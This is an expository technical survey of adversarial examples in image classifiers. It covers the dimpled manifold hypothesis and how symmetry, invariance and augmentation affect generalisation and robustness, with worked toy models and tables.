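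"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes two phases of training. The decision boundary first moves towards the surface on which the data lie, which the paper calls clinging. It then develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training point on the correct side. If the network's output changes steeply with distance from the surface, shallow dimples are enough, and the boundary can bend gently between neighbouring points of different classes. But the steep slope also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small step perpendicular to the surface. The perturbation looks like noise because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction towards any real image of the target class. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

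Shamir and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by approximating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. On CIFAR-10, attacks confined to the approximate surface needed perturbations 6.2 times as long as unrestricted attacks did, while attacks perpendicular to it needed perturbations of almost the same length as unrestricted attacks did.

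These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the classifier is roughly linear near an image and its gradient points in a random direction. In d dimensions, the gradient's component along a k-dimensional surface is about √(k/d) of its full length. An attack confined to the surface then has to be about √(d/k) times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect, even if the network is no more sensitive to perpendicular directions than to others.

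| Dataset | Input dimensions | Surface dimensions | On-manifold attack, relative length | Expected for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the gradient is more perpendicular to the surface than a random direction would be. On MNIST, the gradient lies along the surface about twice as much as a random direction would. Shamir and colleagues use the same random baseline to measure how perpendicular unrestricted attacks are, and again only CIFAR-10 exceeds it.

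The approximate surface is also too far from the images to show whether the attacks leave the true surface. The average l2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its rebuilt version was 7.88, while the average attack moved an image by about 0.30. The paper's mean squared error implies a smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is larger than the average attack.

Shamir and colleagues write that networks develop large perpendicular gradients because such gradients make training easier. The derivation of untrained weights suggests a different origin for the steep slope. If the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, the first-layer weights in the perpendicular directions keep their initial values. The three-dimensional picture cannot show which explanation is right, because its sheet is at height 0.5 and misses the origin, so training can change the weights in its only perpendicular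 direction.

Leftover weights cannot explain why attacks transfer between networks. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier has the same trained weight but its own random signs on the other 999 coordinates. The perturbation that lowers the first classifier's output from 5 to 0 lowers the second's only to about 4.5. In Nakkiran's experiment, however, ordinary PGD attacks fooled a newly trained network about half the time. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their account and hope that the common shape of the image surface will help explain it.

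They also offer an explanation of the wrong-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In a version with two classes, the attack moves every cat picture slightly below the surface and every picture of the other class slightly above it, and the labels are then swapped. A new network can learn to separate the classes by height, which may give it a boundary like the original one and correct answers on unaltered images. This works only if height is an easier cue than position on the surface, which is not the case in the linear example. There, a new linear classifier that starts from zero and trains on the two points, each moved a distance of 0.6 and given the other's label, relies mainly on the first coordinate and misclassifies both original points.

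Another objection comes from *Discussion and Author Responses*, the reply by Ilyas and colleagues to their critics, which predates the dimpled-manifold paper. Ordinary training on their rebuilt images gave a much more robust network, so no single part of the standard training method can be the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. A possible off-manifold explanation is that the rebuilt images may vary in more directions than real ones and so train more of the weights, but this would need to be measured.

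### Errors on the surface and errors off it

Adversarial examples can stay on the data surface, contrary to the strongest claim of the off-manifold account. On the concentric spheres, an attack confined to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. On CIRCLES and Squiggles, networks classify points on the surface well and make most of their errors away from it. The difference comes from how many dimensions the surface has and how densely the training data cover it.

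Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the spheres as under-sampled. Placing a training point within 0.3 of every point on a 499-dimensional sphere of radius 1 would take more than 10²⁶⁰ points, and Gilmer and colleagues used 50 million. The network therefore has to extrapolate across almost the whole surface, while only one direction perpendicular to the surface is available for errors off it. On the inner circle of CIRCLES, 1,000 random points are on average about 0.006 apart, which leaves little room for errors between them, but the network could still fail in the perpendicular directions, of which there can be hundreds.

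Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, studied a case in between. They kept the radii of 1 and 1.3 but used spheres of 25 or 50 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space. An ordinary network made no errors on the test points, yet PGD found adversarial examples. The isoperimetric bound depends on the dimension of the sphere, not of the input. With an error rate of one in a million, it allows errors on a 50-dimensional sphere to be more than 0.6 from a typical point, compared with 0.21 in the original task. Rare errors on the surface therefore no longer have to be close to most points. The attack could leave the spheres, so the experiment does not show directly whether it found errors on them or off them.

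Chetan and Kwatra also trained a network to predict the distance from an input to each sphere, using half a million points on the spheres and six million at known distances of up to 0.14 from them. This network was much more robust than the ordinary network and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This suggests that many of the ordinary network's errors came from the lack of training data off the surface.

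The two kinds of error can move in opposite directions. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their images to 120 pixels, test accuracy rose to 99.59% and accuracy under the strongest on-manifold attack rose from 94.8% to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to attacks on the images' pixels.

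## How symmetry in the data affects generalisation

A large movement along the data surface can leave the label unchanged. Shifting a photograph of a dog by ten pixels changes most of the pixel values, but the photograph still shows a dog. Transformations like this often form a group. A group includes the transformation that does nothing, performing any two members in succession gives the same result as some member, and every member can be undone by a member. The eight rotations of a picture by multiples of 45° form a cyclic group, because repeating the 45° rotation produces all eight.

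The orbit of an input is the set of all versions that the group produces from it. A picture's orbit under these eight rotations contains up to eight pictures. The orbit of a point on a sphere under all rotations is the whole sphere.

### Four meanings of symmetry

Researchers who write that a problem "has a symmetry" may mean any of four properties. Here g stands for any member of the group.

- Invariant labels: c(gx) = c(x), so the true label is the same throughout an orbit.
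- Invariant distribution: x and gx are equally likely, so the data are spread evenly over each orbit.
- Invariant classifier: h(gx) = h(x), so the classifier gives one answer for the whole orbit.
- Indifferent training algorithm: applying the same g to every training input and every test input does not change the predictions. If training starts from random weights, it does not change their distribution.

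*Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning* (Xiao and Pennington, 2022) distinguishes the invariance of a learning algorithm from the invariance of a classifier. The concentric spheres show the difference. Rotating the spheres changes neither the labels nor the distribution. If a fully connected network starts from normally distributed weights, rotating all the training and test data together also leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged, a property the paper calls algorithmic invariance. But the ReLU network trained on the spheres was not an invariant classifier, since it misclassified some points on a sphere and classified others correctly.

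### Why a correct invariance saves examples

Averaging turns any predictor f into an invariant one, f̄(x), which is the mean of f(gx) over all members g of the group. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument by Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) that, if the labels and the distribution are both invariant, averaging can improve a predictor but cannot make it worse.

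Let f* be the true rule and h any invariant function, and let E stand for the average over the data. Since x and gx are equally likely,

E[f(x)h(x)] = E[f(gx)h(gx)] = E[f(gx)h(x)].

Averaging over g gives E[f·h] = E[f̄·h]. The difference f − f̄ is therefore uncorrelated with every invariant function, including f̄ − f*. Expanding the square then gives

E[(f − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f − f̄)²].

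The left side is the squared error of the original predictor, and the first term on the right is the squared error of the averaged predictor. Averaging removes the last term, which measures how much f varies within orbits.

For linear regression, the saving has an exact size. Suppose that a learner fits d weights to n examples by least squares, the inputs are Gaussian, the labels have noise of variance σ², and n is greater than d + 1. If d₀ is the number of independent directions that the group leaves unchanged, the expected errors beyond the noise are:

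- Ordinary regression: σ²d/(n − d − 1)
- Ordinary regression, averaged after training: σ²d₀/(n − d − 1)
- Regression restricted to invariant rules: σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1)

For example, if images have ten rows of ten pixels, d = 100. If the group shifts all the rows sideways together, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the other, an invariant linear rule can use only the ten row totals, so d₀ = 10. Reaching an error of one tenth of the noise variance takes 1,101 examples with ordinary regression, 201 with averaging after training, and 111 with the built-in invariance.

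Most theoretical results of this kind assume an invariant distribution. Lawrence and colleagues cite *Learning with Invariances in Random Features and Kernel Models* (2021), by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, as another example. These results also concern ordinary error, and an invariance that reduces it can either raise or lower adversarial robustness.

### The cost of an indifferent training algorithm

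An algorithm that is invariant to too many transformations needs more examples, because it cannot use any structure that those transformations destroy. Xiao and Pennington list the transformations that several kinds of network are invariant to, assuming normally distributed initial weights.

| Network | Transformations that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | Any rotation of the whole list of input values |
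| Locally connected (small filters, different at each position) | A separate rotation of the three colour values at each pixel |
| Convolutional | The same rotation of the three colour values at every pixel |

Rotating the whole list of input values mixes all the pixels, so the picture looks like noise rather than a turned copy of itself. A fully connected network learns equally well from these scrambled images, so it cannot benefit from neighbouring pixels being related. A convolutional network's learning is unaffected only by changes of colour that leave the picture recognisable.

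A simple regression problem gives a lower bound on the error of a rotation-invariant learner. Suppose the input is d independent standard normal numbers and the label equals the first one, without noise. A rotation-invariant learner has the same expected error when the label is uᵀx for any other unit vector u, so its error on the original problem equals its average error over all directions u. After n examples, with n less than d, the training data determine only the part of u that lies in the span of the training inputs. The remainder has an average squared length of 1 − n/d and is equally likely to point either way, so the best estimate of it is zero. The expected squared error is therefore at least 1 − n/d of the label's variance.

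With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, 1,536 examples leave at least half of the variance unexplained. A learner that compares the label with each coordinate finds the right coordinate from a single example. The bound does not cover fully connected networks whose starting weights are independent but not normally distributed, because these networks are invariant only to reordering of the input values.

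Structure built into a network matters less when data are plentiful. Xiao and Pennington point out that attention-based image models lack even the shift symmetry of convolutional networks but perform about as well when trained on very large datasets.

### A symmetry shown for only some classes

A network without a built-in invariance might still learn one from its data. Most people would expect a child who has seen toys from every side to recognise an overturned chair, even if the child has seen chairs from only a few sides. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether ordinary networks can similarly transfer a symmetry from classes seen under all its transformations to classes seen under only some.

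One experiment used N rotated copies of every MNIST digit, at equally spaced angles around the full circle. The training data left out all upright copies of one digit, such as 5, but included 5s at every other angle and the other nine digits at every angle. A network that had learned that rotation never changes a digit's identity would recognise the upright 5s.

Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them using attention. They repeated the test with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class. With eight angles, all three networks did about as well on ordinary test images as on training images, but much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, so grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy, did not occur within that period. Accuracy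 on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

The digits 6 and 9 make the test harder than it should be, because an upright 6 looks much like an upside-down 9, and the training data contain upside-down 9s labelled 9. A network that had learned the symmetry perfectly could still confuse the two. This is less of a problem for the other eight digits.

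### Points on two circles

To explain the gradual improvement, Perin and Deny designed a toy distribution in three dimensions. Two circles of radius 1 lie in parallel planes a distance Δ apart. Each circle has N evenly spaced points, and the points on one circle are opposite the midpoints of the gaps on the other. Points on one circle are labelled +1 and points on the other −1. The learner trains on all the points except one and has to predict its label.

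The learner is kernel regression with the same radial (Gaussian) kernel as the earlier SVMs, with similarity written here as exp(−L²r²). The prediction for a new point is a weighted sum of that point's similarities to the training points, with weights chosen to reproduce every training label.

If the 2N points are numbered in order of angle, they alternate between the circles, and the distance between two points depends only on how many steps apart they are. The similarity matrix K is therefore circulant, meaning each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves around the circle, and its eigenvalue λₖ measures how much of the wave with k cycles the kernel contains. The alternating labels +1, −1, +1, … are the wave with the highest possible frequency, N cycles.

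The prediction error follows from these facts. Let y be the list of true labels and μ the prediction for the missing point, which is point 0. If the learner received μ as the label of that point, it would have nothing to correct there and would give the point a weight of zero. The weights are K⁻¹ times the list of labels, so

(K⁻¹y)₀ + (μ − y₀)(K⁻¹)₀₀ = 0.

Because y is an eigenvector, K⁻¹y = y/λ_N. Each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of all the inverse eigenvalues, written ⟨1/λ⟩. For a true label of +1, the error is therefore

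1 − μ = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩.

If the error exceeds 1, the prediction has the wrong sign. The learner succeeds only if λ_N is large compared with a typical eigenvalue, as measured by this average.

Separating the classes increases λ_N. If aₖ are the eigenvalues when the circles coincide and s = exp(−L²Δ²), then

λ_N = ½(1 + s)·a_N + ½(1 − s)·a₀.

When Δ = 0, λ_N equals a_N, the smallest eigenvalue, because a Gaussian kernel contains little of any rapid oscillation. As the circles move apart, λ_N approaches half of a₀, the largest. Adding points increases the denominator of the error formula. It introduces more frequencies that the kernel hardly contains, and their inverse eigenvalues are very large. With L = 1, the formula gives these errors:

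| Distance between the circles | 4 points per circle | 8 points per circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

Denser orbits help only if the classes are separated. When the circles coincide, every neighbour of the missing point has the opposite label, and doubling the number of points makes the prediction worse. When the circles are a distance 1 apart, doubling the number of points changes the prediction from narrowly wrong to clearly right. The learner does not use the fact that both classes are orbits of the same group in either case, and succeeds when enough of the nearby points have the right label.

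### From circles to digits

The same formula applies approximately to very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled starting weights, training a network by gradient descent on the squared error is equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's design and does not change during training. For a fully connected network and inputs of equal length, this kernel depends only on the dot product of the two inputs. Rotating both images by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, apart from small effects of the pixel grid, so the kernel matrix for a single orbit is circulant.

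The orbits of two different digits do not interleave as neatly as the points on the circles. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant. They had no theoretical justification for this step, but the resulting formula closely followed the exact kernel error for pairs of digits with eight rotations each.

The two terms of the formula also corresponded roughly to distances between images. λ_N rose with the distance between the average images of the two orbits, and the average inverse eigenvalue rose as the orbits became smaller. The size of an orbit depends on the image. A perfect ring does not change when it is rotated, while a single bright pixel away from the centre moves to a different place. An ordinary digit is between these extremes, and its rotated versions can be further from it than images of other digits. A learner that relies on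 nearby images therefore has little useful information when the angles are widely spaced.

The failure of networks to notice rotations fits the earlier finding by Shah and colleagues that training favours simple rules. A rotation rule is simple to describe, but trained networks are usually biased towards rules that are smooth across nearby inputs. Perin and Deny see no conflict between that bias and the failure to notice rotations.

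Averaging over all positions in the last layer of a convolutional network builds in the correct invariance for shifted images. Shifting an image then has no effect on the kernel, so many eigenvalues are exactly zero, the denominator of the error formula becomes infinite and the error is zero. Perin and Deny confirmed this on digits shifted sideways with wraparound. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer did not generalise well on the same task, because that layer treats each position differently.

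The averaging network also did surprisingly well on rotated digits, although nothing in its design makes it invariant to rotation. Its errors were very low but not zero, and the formula predicted them less accurately. Perin and Deny suggest that rotated copies of a digit share small local patterns, which the averaging layer collects wherever they appear. A version with non-overlapping filters failed on some pairs of digits. A network can therefore generalise well to rotations because of a different symmetry in its design, which qualifies Perin and Deny's conclusion that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry.

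### How much depends on infinite width

Real networks can adapt their kernels to the symmetry of the data, unlike networks of infinite width, whose kernels are fixed. Perin and Deny cite evidence that a finite network's kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data and becomes better suited to the task.

Their own tests of finite networks support the theory on a small scale. On pairs of digits, the errors of a trained network with one hidden layer broadly matched the formula. They also trained a network with two hidden layers on all ten classes, using 13 original images per class and their rotations. As the number of angles grew, its accuracy on the missing pose rose at about the rate the theory predicted, with no sudden improvement that would suggest it had discovered the symmetry. With several images per class, however, the formula predicted which datasets were harder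 but not the size of the errors.

Infinite width can also change the symmetry of the training algorithm. According to Xiao and Pennington, a convolutional network without an averaging layer becomes invariant to a separate colour rotation at each pixel when its width is infinite, just like a locally connected network, but is not invariant at finite width. The limit removes part of what distinguishes a convolutional network, which is a reason to trust the theory less for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones.

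Perin and Deny observed the failure with eight angles in three ordinary finite networks, so it does not depend on the theory. How general it is remains uncertain. They acknowledge that other starting weights, deeper networks or larger datasets such as ImageNet might give a different result. They also report that methods that train on pairs of an image and its transformed version transfer rotations to new classes to some extent.

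### Data that are not spread evenly over their orbits

If a network does not learn a symmetry from partial data, the symmetry can be built into the network or encouraged through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training inputs. Both methods can increase the error on ordinary test data, even when the labels are invariant under the symmetry. Lawrence and colleagues studied why, using the term distributional symmetry breaking for data in which an input x and its transformed version gx are not equally likely. For example, photographs usually show coffee mugs upright with the handle at the side, but show baseballs in every orientation.

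The argument for averaging fails on such data because f − f̄ can be correlated with invariant functions. Lawrence and colleagues give an example in which the group consists of all reorderings of three coordinates, so the only invariant linear feature is their sum. Suppose this feature, scaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two non-invariant features that are uncorrelated with each other. Those two features then almost determine it. Least squares therefore estimates the individual weights poorly, but the errors mostly cancel on data from this distribution because the features are correlated. Averaging after training removes the non-invariant features, so the error in the remaining weight is no longer cancelled. With 104 examples, this raises the expected error from 0.03 to 0.50 times the noise variance. Building in the invariance before training instead reduces it to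 0.01 times the noise variance.

When there are more examples than features, building invariance to the data's symmetry into the model provably always helps least-squares regression. Augmenting the data with every transformation in the symmetry group has the same effect. This guarantee does not hold when there are more features than examples, which is closer to the situation of a large network.

Their toy model for that case has 100 training examples and 500 features, of which 200 are invariant. In 50 directions, an invariant feature and a non-invariant one always vary together, with variance 1. All other directions have a much smaller variance. The true rule uses only invariant features, and the noise has variance 0.25. The table compares this with fully symmetric data, in which all directions have the same variance. Its values come from their formulas for very large datasets with these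 proportions and assume that the true rule's weight vector has length 1.

| Data | Learner | Error from missing the rule | Error from fitting noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Symmetric | Augmented | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Strongly coupled | Ordinary | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Strongly coupled | Augmented | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Augmentation always does some harm in this example, because the learner fits the noise in its training labels exactly and removing 300 features leaves fewer directions over which to spread that noise. The benefit of ignoring irrelevant features outweighs this harm on symmetric data. When the data is strongly coupled, the ordinary learner already finds the relevant part of the rule, so augmentation only does harm. Simulations by Lawrence and colleagues with 200 repetitions also showed that augmentation was worse when the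 coupling was strong.

### Rotations in real datasets

To measure how unevenly a dataset covers its orbits, Lawrence and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish original inputs from randomly transformed ones. An accuracy of 50% means the network found no difference. For the four rotations by multiples of 90°, the maximum accuracy is 87.5%, because one random rotation in four leaves the picture unchanged. On MNIST, the network came very close to this maximum.

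Three-dimensional datasets were also strongly aligned. The detector reached 98.3% on QM9, a collection of 133,000 small molecules, and about 90% on QM7b, a smaller collection. It reached over 90% on ModelNet40, which contains computer models of objects in 40 categories. The alignment in QM9 probably comes from the software that generated the molecules' shapes, so it has no physical meaning.

The researchers then compared three ways of training. The first used no rotations, the second used random rotations, and the third used an equivariant network. When the input is rotated, an equivariant network's output rotates with it if the output is a direction, and stays the same if the output is a label or a single number. They tested all three on data in the original orientations. The figures for molecules are average errors, so lower is better.

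| Task | No rotations | Random rotations | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM7b, dipole moment | 100 | 52 | 41 |
| QM7b, polarisability | 7.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| QM9, size of dipole moment | 275 | 245 | 131 |

Training with rotations reduced accuracy on ModelNet40 by 16 percentage points, but it improved predictions for molecules, even though the molecular datasets are also strongly aligned. Uneven coverage of the orbits therefore does not by itself make augmentation harmful. The drop in accuracy on ModelNet40 also depends on whether the test objects are rotated. On rotated test objects, the network trained without rotations was right only 16.9% of the time.

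One possible explanation is that orientation helps predict the label in some datasets and not in others. Lawrence and colleagues tested this by predicting the label from an estimate of the object's orientation alone. On ModelNet40 the accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For the molecular properties they tested, orientation reduced the error by only a few per cent. They also rotated the QM7b molecules so that every dipole moment pointed along the same axis, which makes orientation highly informative. A network trained without rotations then outperformed an equivariant one. This is good evidence that informative orientations can make equivariance harmful. However, the ModelNet40 test was crude and showed a gain of under four percentage points, so it does not establish that informative orientations account for the whole loss on that dataset.

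Lawrence and colleagues suggest that equivariance helps with molecules because small groups of atoms occur in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned, so a network can apply what it learns about a group in one orientation to the same group in another. Their detector distinguished original from rotated data with 98.3% accuracy on whole molecules from QM9, but only 65.9% on small neighbourhoods of atoms. Small patches of ModelNet40 objects were also hard to distinguish from rotated ones, with 55.6% accuracy for patches of ten points. Equivariance did not help there, so varied local orientations are not enough to produce the benefit, though they may be necessary.

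## When an invariant classifier is less robust, and when it is more

Building a symmetry into a classifier can reduce the number of training examples it needs, but it can also move the decision boundary closer to the data. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a dataset of two images. Both have a grey background (value 0). One has a single white pixel (value 1), and the other has a single black pixel (value −1) in the same place. Shifts wrap around at the edges.

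The two images are a distance of 2 apart, so the best boundary is at a distance of 1 from each. A fully connected network trained on them came close to this distance, and the attacked images were nearly plain grey. A shift-invariant convolutional network trained on the same images failed at a distance of about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, and its attacked images looked just like the originals.

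### What a flat, shift-invariant boundary can use

Suppose a linear classifier outputs "white" when wᵀx + b is positive, and is correct wherever the dot is. With the dot at pixel i, the white image is (wᵢ + b)/‖w‖ from the boundary and the black image is (wᵢ − b)/‖w‖ from it. The smaller of these distances is at most wᵢ/‖w‖. The squares of the d weights add up to ‖w‖², so the smallest weight is at most ‖w‖/√d. For at least one dot position, the white or black image is therefore at most 1/√d from the boundary. The classifier reaches this limit only if b is zero and all the weights are equal, in which case it classifies by the sign of the sum of the pixels.

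Singla and colleagues prove the general version. Over all d shifts of an image x, the average of wᵀx is

(Σ wᵢ)(Σ xᵢ)/d,

which depends on the image only through its total brightness. If every shift of every image in a class is on the correct side of a flat boundary, these averages are too. A flat boundary can therefore separate all the shifted images only if the two classes have ranges of total brightness that do not overlap. The best such boundary has equal weights, and the full gap between the classes is the difference in total brightness divided by √d. For the dots, the totals are 1 and −1, so each image is 1/√d from the boundary.

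For a 32 by 32 pixel image, this distance is about 0.03. If the attacker darkens every pixel by just over 0.001, the total brightness of the white-dot image falls below zero.

### The same boundary in wide convolutional networks

A convolutional network can have a curved decision boundary, so the linear theorem does not explain why the trained network was fragile. Singla and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to provide an explanation for infinitely wide networks. They considered two-layer networks without bias terms, trained on an image x and its negative −x.

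By symmetry, the prediction for a new image z is proportional to the difference between its similarities to the two training images. For a fully connected network, the parts of the kernel that depend on the angle in a non-linear way cancel, leaving

k(z, x) − k(z, −x) = 2zᵀx.

The boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to x, which is the most robust choice. The kernel of a convolutional network that averages over all positions is the average of k over every pair of patches, with one patch from each image. The same cancellation happens within each pair, and adding up the results gives a multiple of

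(Σ zᵢ)(Σ xᵢ).

The network again responds only to total brightness. The result holds for any image x and its negative, provided the total brightness of x is not zero. The cancellation depends on the training images being exact negatives of each other, so it provides little evidence about networks trained on many different images.

### How close the orbits come

Invariance alone does not explain the distance of 0.03. The orbits of the white-dot and black-dot images each contain one image for every position of the dot. The closest images from the two orbits have their dots in different places, so they differ by 1 in two pixels and are √2 apart.

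A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearer orbit is shift-invariant. It compares how far the brightest pixel is above grey with how far the darkest is below. The smallest perturbation that fools it on a white dot lowers the dot from 1 to 0.5 and another pixel from 0 to −0.5. This perturbation has length √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71, regardless of the number of pixels.

| Rule for the dots, 32 by 32 pixels | Shift-invariant | Flat boundary | Robust radius |
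|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the dot's own pixel | No | Yes | 1 |
| Nearest orbit | Yes | No | 0.71 |
| Sign of total brightness | Yes | Yes | 0.03 |

Invariance reduces the robust radius by about 29% here, and also requiring a flat boundary removes nearly all the rest. A convolutional network can match the nearest-orbit rule on these images. It needs one unit at each position that outputs max(0, z − 0.29) for a pixel value z, and another that outputs max(0, −z − 0.29). Comparing the sums of the two kinds of unit gives a shift-invariant classifier with a robust radius of 0.71, because the thresholds block changes of 0.001 however many pixels they affect. Shift invariance therefore allows a much better boundary than the one Singla and colleagues' network learned, so the network failed because of that boundary.

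The same reasoning limits how robust any invariant classifier can be. Let x and y be correctly classified inputs from different classes, and let D be the smallest distance between a member of x's orbit and a member of y's. The classifier assigns different classes to the two closest members, so its output changes somewhere on the line between them, within D/2 of one of them. Shifts and rotations preserve l2 distances, so an invariant classifier has the same robust radius throughout an orbit. At least one of x and y therefore has a robust radius of at most D/2. The nearest-orbit rule achieves this limit for the closest pair of orbits, because a perturbation of length t changes the distance to any orbit by at most t.

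Invariance reduces the best achievable robustness only when it brings the classes closer together than the original data points are. Shift invariance has no such effect if the data already include every shift of every image, but in other cases the reduction can be severe. Suppose each of two classes contains a single 32 by 32 image with pixel values of 1 and −1. One image has alternating white and black columns, and the other has the colours swapped and one pixel brighter by 0.1. The images are about 64 apart in Euclidean distance. Shifting one of them by a single column makes them match except for the brighter pixel, so their orbits (the sets of all their shifts) are only 0.1 apart, and no shift-invariant classifier can have a robust radius above 0.05 on both images.

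Concentric spheres show the benefit of the right invariance. Each sphere is a single orbit under rotation, so the gap of 0.3 is the same with or without the invariance. A rotation-invariant rule can depend only on the length of the input, and the earlier rule with a threshold at 1.15 reaches the limit of 0.15. Such a rule is entirely right or entirely wrong on each sphere, so it cannot have the rare, scattered errors that attacks found on the spheres in the trained ReLU network. A linear classifier that is invariant to every rotation would be useless here, because it gives the same answer everywhere.

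### Random vectors and waves

Making a network shift-invariant is similar to training it on every shift of every example. Singla and colleagues asked why these extra examples would reduce robustness when more data usually help. They suspected that shifting increases the number of dimensions the data occupy, and they tested this on two more toy distributions with d = 2,000.

In one distribution, each class contains n random vectors at right angles to one another. The shifts of even a single random vector span all 2,000 dimensions. In the other distribution, the vectors are sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave produces a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifted data span no more dimensions than the original data. The table gives the average l2 distance to an adversarial example.

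| Data and network | 50 vectors per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shift-invariant network was less robust than the other architecture on random vectors but more robust on waves, so shift invariance is not harmful in itself.

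The orbit limit does not explain the reversal. For waves of length 1, the closest orbits are √2 apart, which allows a robust radius of 0.71. For random vectors of length 1, a few shifted pairs are slightly closer, which lowers the limit to about 0.66. The convolutional network was far below the limit on both datasets. Waves have a total brightness of zero, so a flat shift-invariant boundary cannot separate them and the network had to learn a curved one. The random vectors almost certainly need a curved boundary too, because their brightness varies at random in both classes. The reversal may occur because a network that averages over positions mostly detects which local patterns are common. Those patterns differ clearly between frequencies but hardly at all between two random vectors.

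Singla and colleagues then separated the effect of dimension from the effect of the margin, which they define as the full gap between the classes. They added a shared component of length p to every random vector in a class, using a different direction for each class. Adding more vectors still raises the dimension, but the gap stays at or above √2·p. They tested only fully connected networks because they had not controlled the gap between shifted copies.

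The best flat boundary for these data is √(p²/2 + 1/(2n)) from each class, which gives a useful comparison.

| Vectors per class | p | Measured distance | Best flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.218 |

Quadrupling the number of vectors nearly halved the distance without the shared component, but made little difference with p = 0.3. Singla and colleagues conclude that the margin of a linear classifier predicts robustness better than dimension does. As on the orthogonal clusters of Frei and colleagues, the distances are close to what a flat boundary would give and far below the 0.71 that a nearest-neighbour rule would guarantee.

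### Shift invariance in image networks

Singla and colleagues found that, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of small clothing pictures), fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional networks of similar accuracy. They measured shift invariance by consistency, the percentage of the time a network's prediction stays the same when the image shifts.

In comparisons between larger networks, the less consistent ones were also more robust. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an older convolutional design that ends in fully connected layers, had a consistency of 35%, while ResNets were above 75%. AlexNet was less accurate on unaltered images but lost accuracy more slowly under attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet's consistency was 78%, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks, and it was again the most robust. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 78%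 and 84%, were more robust than two ResNets, at 87% and 88%, that had trained on the same two sets of photographs.

This evidence dates from 2021 and has several confounds. AlexNet and a ResNet also differ in depth, accuracy and normalisation, the rescaling of a network's internal activity during training. Singla and colleagues checked only normalisation, by showing that VGG networks, which have another design, were less robust than AlexNet even without it. Transformers process images differently, and the gap in consistency between 84% and 87% is small. The PGD attack in the tests on small datasets used ten steps and one random start, so it may have missed errors, possibly more in some designs than in others.

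A fairer comparison keeps the architecture and training the same and changes only the invariance. Singla and colleagues did this on MNIST with one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Padding wraps the image around its edges, so each filter fits in more positions, and the network averages its responses across them. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, consistency rose from 18% to 98% and the networks became less robust. This is the paper's clearest evidence that shift invariance reduces robustness on images, though it covers only shallow networks and simple digits.

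### Rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, report a similar trade-off for rotations. Their theory adapts the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong coordinate matches the label y with probability p. In their version, the d weak coordinates have means 2cᵢy/√d, where c is a fixed list of +1s and −1s, and a transformation shifts these coordinates cyclically. A classifier that relies on the original order loses accuracy after such a shift. In one case, the most accurate classifier drops from at least 97% accuracy to at most 85%.

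The attacker has an l-infinity budget of 4/√d, according to the *Supplementary Material*. This is enough to make an unshifted input from one class look like a shifted input from the other, except in the strong coordinate. A classifier with error rate η under attack therefore has an accuracy of at most ηp/(1 − p) on randomly shifted inputs.

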